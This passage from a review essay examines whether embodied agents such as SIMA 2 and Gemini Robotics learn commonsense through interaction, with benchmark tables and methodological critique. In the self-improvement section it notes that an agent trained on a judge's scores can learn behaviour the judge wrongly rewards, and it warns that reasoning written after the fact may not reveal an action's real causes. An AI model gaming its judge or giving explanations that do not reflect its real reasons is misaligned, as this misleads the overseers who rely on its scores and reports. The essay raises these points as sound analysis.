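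Programmers can also avoid writing the rules at all. The simulator in *VLA-RFT* (2025) is a neural network that learned from real interaction data to predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. After fewer than 400 steps of practice in it, a robot model outperformed strong models trained only by imitation. This answers the objection better than general laws do, since the simulator's knowledge comes from the world. But the experiment measured the robot's actions and didn't test whether it understood sentences any better.

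### Is experience written down still just text?

Xiang and colleagues trained their models on written stories about Tom, Mary and the plate, but the models did not act in VirtualHome themselves. They were much like the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, which only reads telegrams. If a model can't learn what words mean from text, it can't learn it from these stories either.

For the claim that agents can acquire commonsense knowledge through interaction, though, the source of the knowledge matters more than its form. A simulator records every room a plate passes through, so it can make up for some of the reporting bias in ordinary text. This addresses the problem of missing knowledge well, but it gives up part of the original idea, because one agent can interact while another reads about it.

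It also isn't clear that these stories need a simulator. A short program that tracks who is holding what could write thousands of stories about Tom and Mary. To show that VirtualHome contributed something, researchers would have to train one model on its records and another on stories from such a program, and compare them.

The objection is weaker against agents that learn from pictures and their own actions, like those of Chaplot and colleagues and of Bredis and colleagues. PIGLeT falls in between because it learned from changes in the simulator but received them as lists of named attributes, which are already rather like a description in words.

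One comparison suggests that a model can learn more by attempting questions than by reading solutions, even when everything is text. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained one copy of their 32-billion-parameter model on 200,000 worked solutions that stronger models wrote for questions from the simulator. Its olympiad score fell from 19.8 to 15.9 percent. Another copy answered about 6,400 questions itself and was rewarded according to the simulator's results. Its score rose to 25.2 percent. The researchers suspect that copying solutions changed the first copy too much and made it lose reasoning ability. The second copy practised only answering questions and never chose what to try in the simulator.

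## SIMA 2 and Gemini Robotics: general agents that follow language

PIGLeT and its successors were trained on a narrow range of tasks and improved mostly at similar ones. Google DeepMind has been training agents to do whatever a person asks in many settings. Its SIMA 2 agent plays video games, and its Gemini Robotics models control robots. Both build on Gemini, Google's family of vision-language models, so they start with a great deal of knowledge from the web.

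The work began with *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), in which DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents to imitate people who had instructed and questioned one another in a simulated playroom. The group used another trained agent to play the person's part, though training with people would have been ideal. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) moved the agents to a "Playhouse" with several rooms. It explained that imitation should come before learning from rewards, because people are unlikely to keep talking to an agent that acts at random. SIMA 2 still does part of its training in the Playhouse.

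### A Gemini model at the keyboard

The first SIMA, which Google DeepMind (2024) trained on a variety of video games, could follow short instructions such as "Go to the campfire". It had learned language only from the text that accompanied recorded play, so its vocabulary was limited to that text, and it couldn't reply. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team replaced that agent with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini.

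SIMA 2 sees the same screen as a human player and gets no other information from the game. It writes text, which can include private reasoning, a reply to the user, and commands that a simple program turns into key presses and mouse movements. In one example, a user says "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato." SIMA 2 reasons that this must be the red house down the street, replies, and walks there. The knowledge that ripe tomatoes are red almost certainly came from Gemini's pretraining, but SIMA 2 had to learn from games how to steer a character down a street.

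SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Its training in games was only in English, so this is a clear case of inherited knowledge.

The training had three parts:

1. *Imitating people.* Most of the data is recorded human play. Some players played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with a "setter" giving live instructions and a "solver" carrying them out. Live instructions are more reliable, because a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do.
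2. *Learning to reason and talk while playing.* Players don't write down their thoughts, so Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* SIMA 2 attempted tasks whose results a program could check. It earned a reward for completing a task or correctly answering a question about the scene.

SIMA 2 learned from reasoning that Gemini Pro wrote after the player had already acted, so it learned to give explanations that fit an action, whether or not they were the player's real reasons. SIMA 2 writes its own reasoning before it acts, so that reasoning can affect what it does. But a researcher looking for missing knowledge shouldn't assume that the reasoning reveals the cause of a mistake.

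### Familiar games and new ones

In its ten training environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA. It nearly matched experienced human players under the same time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without time limits.

SIMA 2 was weaker at gathering resources and at combat, which includes hunting. To catch a deer in the game Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and attack quickly. The instruction to hunt a deer includes none of this. The SIMA Team attributes the weakness in combat partly to the fast movements required, but doesn't say whether the agent approached from upwind. Adding "stay downwind" to the instruction would be one way to test this.

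The team also tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. It had never played either game. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than ten points in each. In Minecraft, it completed 26 kinds of task, while the first SIMA completed only two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. There is a lot of writing about Minecraft on the web, and the SIMA Team credits Gemini's general knowledge for much of this difference.

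On a sample of the tasks, people who had never played these games succeeded on 19 percent of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32 percent in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a human beginner, but also reports that people stopped being beginners after two or three tasks because they had learned how the game worked. That speed of learning matters more for the acquisition claim than success on the first attempt.

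People guided SIMA 2 with instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game about cleaning up a planet. It had never used the game's suction tool, but it read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button. To do this, it combined its inherited ability to read with a familiar way of controlling a character.

### What Gemini could do before it played

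The SIMA Team also gave the game tasks to Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2 percent of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0 percent, even after the team put considerable work into the models' instructions. The team concludes that competent action doesn't emerge from pretraining on text and images, and that a model has to learn it separately.

That seems right for action as a whole, but it doesn't show what the untrained models lacked. A model may have learned that chopping down a tree takes an axe and still fail to point the mouse at the tree. The models that Berman and colleagues tested on robots had a similar problem, and simple measuring aids helped.

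One way to separate the two would be to let an untrained model decide what to do and have SIMA 2 carry it out. The SIMA Team built such a system, in which Gemini Pro watches the recent video, keeps a written summary and gives SIMA 2 instructions. The system built a campfire by following a diagram and obeyed a user who began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". But these are demonstrations without success rates, so they don't show how many of the untrained models' failures came from the controls.

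The opposite comparison is missing too. To measure what Gemini's pretraining contributed, researchers would have to train the same network on the same games without that pretraining. The first SIMA is the closest comparison, but SIMA 2 also had newer data, written reasoning and a different training method, so the doubled success rate can't all be credited to pretraining on web data.

Learning to act lowered SIMA 2's scores on general tests. The table shows how they changed, as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

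| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0 | −8.4 |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5 | −15.4 |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3 | −19.5 |

If the original model solved 60 of 100 mathematics problems, the final agent would solve about 51. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor. They are small compared with those of some robot models, which could no longer hold a conversation after training only on actions, but losing a fifth of a science score is not trivial. The losses would probably have been larger if the team had not mixed Gemini's ordinary training data into the game data to prevent forgetting.

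None of these three tests measures everyday knowledge. The scores show that playing games didn't improve the model's general reasoning, but playing could have improved or damaged its understanding of sentences about doors and campfires without changing those scores.

### Setting its own tasks

People learn a new game mostly by playing it, and the SIMA Team wanted SIMA 2 to do this without more human recordings. The team used Gemini for two further jobs:

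1. A task setter looks at the current scene and proposes something the agent can probably do, such as gathering berries.
2. SIMA 2 tries to do it.
3. A judge watches the video and gives it a score from 0 to 100, with points for finishing and for not wasting effort. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the task setter can then concentrate on whatever it does badly.

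In a first experiment in ASKA, the team kept the tasks fixed. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for several hours.

However, the same judge graded both the practice and the final attempts. An agent trained on a judge's scores can learn behavior that the judge wrongly scores highly. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

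A second experiment gives better evidence because progress was visible in the game itself. After practising on tasks from the task setter, the agent followed a person's instructions and built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before. It had also learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike the menus in its training games.

After practice, the agent could put out a campfire and find a rain collector, which it couldn't do before. This looks like what the acquisition claim predicts. However, the judge, a Gemini model, had to recognize a rain collector to tell whether the agent had reached one, and it probably could do so because of pretraining or labels on the screen. SIMA 2 may therefore have learned what a rain collector looks like from the judge, and how to get there from its own attempts. The team didn't test these two kinds of learning separately.

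SIMA 2 also practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces a realistic scene from a description and updates it as the agent moves. After practising in cities, on tasks such as looking for a lollipop in a sweet shop, the agent did better on most tasks in natural settings, such as walking to a red mushroom. What it learned therefore transferred to new places. But the tasks were mainly about navigation, and looking for a lollipop teaches little about mushrooms, so the agent probably got better at searching.

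SIMA 2 can remember only a short stretch of play, because a longer memory would slow its reactions. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) still presents it as DeepMind's current game-playing agent, and describes a new project in an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game with its own economy. The project aims to build agents that keep learning new skills without forgetting old ones and can plan over weeks or months.

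### Packing for London

DeepMind hopes to carry such skills over to robots. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" (NYU Tandon, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*).

DeepMind's robots use a planner and a movement model, much like Gemini Pro and SIMA 2. The planner in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) is Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER for "embodied reasoning"), a vision-language model with extra training in judging positions, making plans and telling whether a step has worked. The movement model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, turns short instructions and camera images into robot movements.

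Suppose someone says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London":

1. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the travel dates and the weather forecast and decides which clothes to take.
2. It sends the movement model an instruction, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".
3. The movement model divides this into actions that take a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
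4. It can divide these again, into steps like "close the gripper", before it moves the arm.
5. The planner watches, and gives the next instruction when it judges that the jacket is in the suitcase.

The user mentioned neither rain nor jackets. The planner looked up the forecast, but it already had the knowledge that people want a waterproof jacket when it rains. Storks and colleagues thought agents might acquire this kind of knowledge through practical tasks, but the planner almost certainly got it from the web. The movement model learned from recordings of robots how to pick up clothes, so most of the common sense is in the planner.

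### When the plan is wrong

The Gemini Robotics Team tested the pair on eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish and choosing ingredients for a mushroom risotto. The team then replaced the planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary vision-language model. The table gives the percentage of steps that failed for each reason.

| Reason for failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
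|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5 | 9 |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6 | 4 |
| Failed movement | 13 | 9 |
| All failures | 44.5 | 22 |

Both planners had web-scale pretraining, so the specialized planner's advantage probably came mostly from its extra training. This means web knowledge wasn't enough for good plans, or at least Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't apply it well. However, the extra training consisted of embodied reasoning problems, not trial and error with a robot.

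Failed movements also became less common, although the movement model was the same. This may be chance, or clearer instructions may have been easier to carry out, in which case some of the apparent clumsiness came from bad planning.

"Wrong plan" is too broad a category for the diagnostic claim because it doesn't separate a planner that lacks the information that a food contains nuts from one that misread the packet.

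The team also drew some of the everyday knowledge that robots need from records of real injuries. In one record, a three-year-old had a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The team turned it into a test question in which a child reaches into a pill organizer and the model must identify the danger and judge its severity. Such records are useful because people write down accidents, even though they seldom write down that pills should stay out of reach. This suggests that researchers can find some missing common sense without waiting for a robot to make a mistake.

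### New tasks and new bodies

The team scored movement partly by how far the robot got through a task. For example, in hanging a hat on a hook, the robot gets 0.5 for grasping the hat, 0.75 for trying to hang it and 1 for succeeding. Google DeepMind's page about the model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, gives these averages.

| What was different from training | Average progress |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
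| Background, lighting or nearby objects | 0.81 |
| Wording or language of the instruction | 0.76 |
| The whole task and its setting | 0.70 |
| The movements required | 0.54 |

The model handled instructions with changed wording well, including misspelled ones such as "Hong the eadphones to te wal". Pretraining probably helps, since the web contains plenty of bad spelling. The model did worst when it had to move differently, which it can't learn from text. But the exact order of the rows is only a rough guide, because they involve different tasks and it would be odd if an entirely new task were easier than a familiar one with new movements.

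A more careful comparison measured what robots can learn from each other. ALOHA, a two-armed robot, had trained mostly on tabletops, while a pair of arms made by Franka had practised taking tools off a vertical panel. A model trained only on ALOHA's recordings did poorly at the panel. It improved considerably with the addition of recordings from other robots and a training method called Motion Transfer, which looks for what the different bodies have in common. A humanoid robot also got better at tasks such as closing a drawer, for which only ALOHA had recordings.

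All of these models started from Gemini, so the improvement must have come from the recordings and the new method. This shows that a robot can use another robot's experience of how to move. The team didn't test whether a model that had learned to hang up tools also got better at understanding sentences about hooks. They also don't report results for a model trained on the same recordings without web pretraining, so we don't know how much of the 0.70 on new tasks came from the web.

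The robots also learned from recordings, not from their own successes and failures. The team lists reinforcement learning among the methods it wants to try next.

### The robots of 2026

DeepMind released a new generation of Gemini Robotics models in July 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a humanoid that, when told "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf. The previous models controlled only a humanoid's upper body.

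Gemini Robotics 2 handles some finger tasks much better than others. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in and 44 percent of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. A lack of everyday knowledge can't easily explain the gap between the two bulb tasks, because anyone who knows how a bulb comes out also knows how it goes in. Screwing it in takes more precision, since the thread has to line up.

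A smaller model that runs on the robot itself can learn to control an unfamiliar body from a few hours of examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that, with more data, the model's success rate rose from 6.7 to 53.3 percent on one new robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 percent on another. The older version reached only 6.7 and 33.3 percent. The model learns quickly from physical examples, but it is learning how to use a particular body. It still has trouble with tasks unlike those in its training, according to the same document.

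The new planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, got most of its knowledge the same way as the old one. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with additional training on embodied reasoning tasks. It is better than the old planner at following events as they happen. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that it could find the moment of an important event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Timing matters because a robot that knows cups overflow could still spill the coffee if it stopped a second late.

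Hansen and Xu asked the planner to judge how far along a task was, choosing among five levels. It was right 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A robot that misjudges its progress can move on before it has finished tightening a bulb, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it didn't know the bulb had to be tight.

Hansen and Xu also tested the planner with three ways of carrying out its instructions: a movement model on a real robot, a movement model in simulation, and a person controlling the robot remotely. The new planner did better than its predecessor with all three. The tests with a person are the most useful for the diagnostic claim, because if a skilled operator follows the instructions exactly and the task still fails, poor execution did not cause the failure. Researchers could then check the instructions for a false assumption about the world, like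 the one about DVD cases that Bhat and colleagues found.
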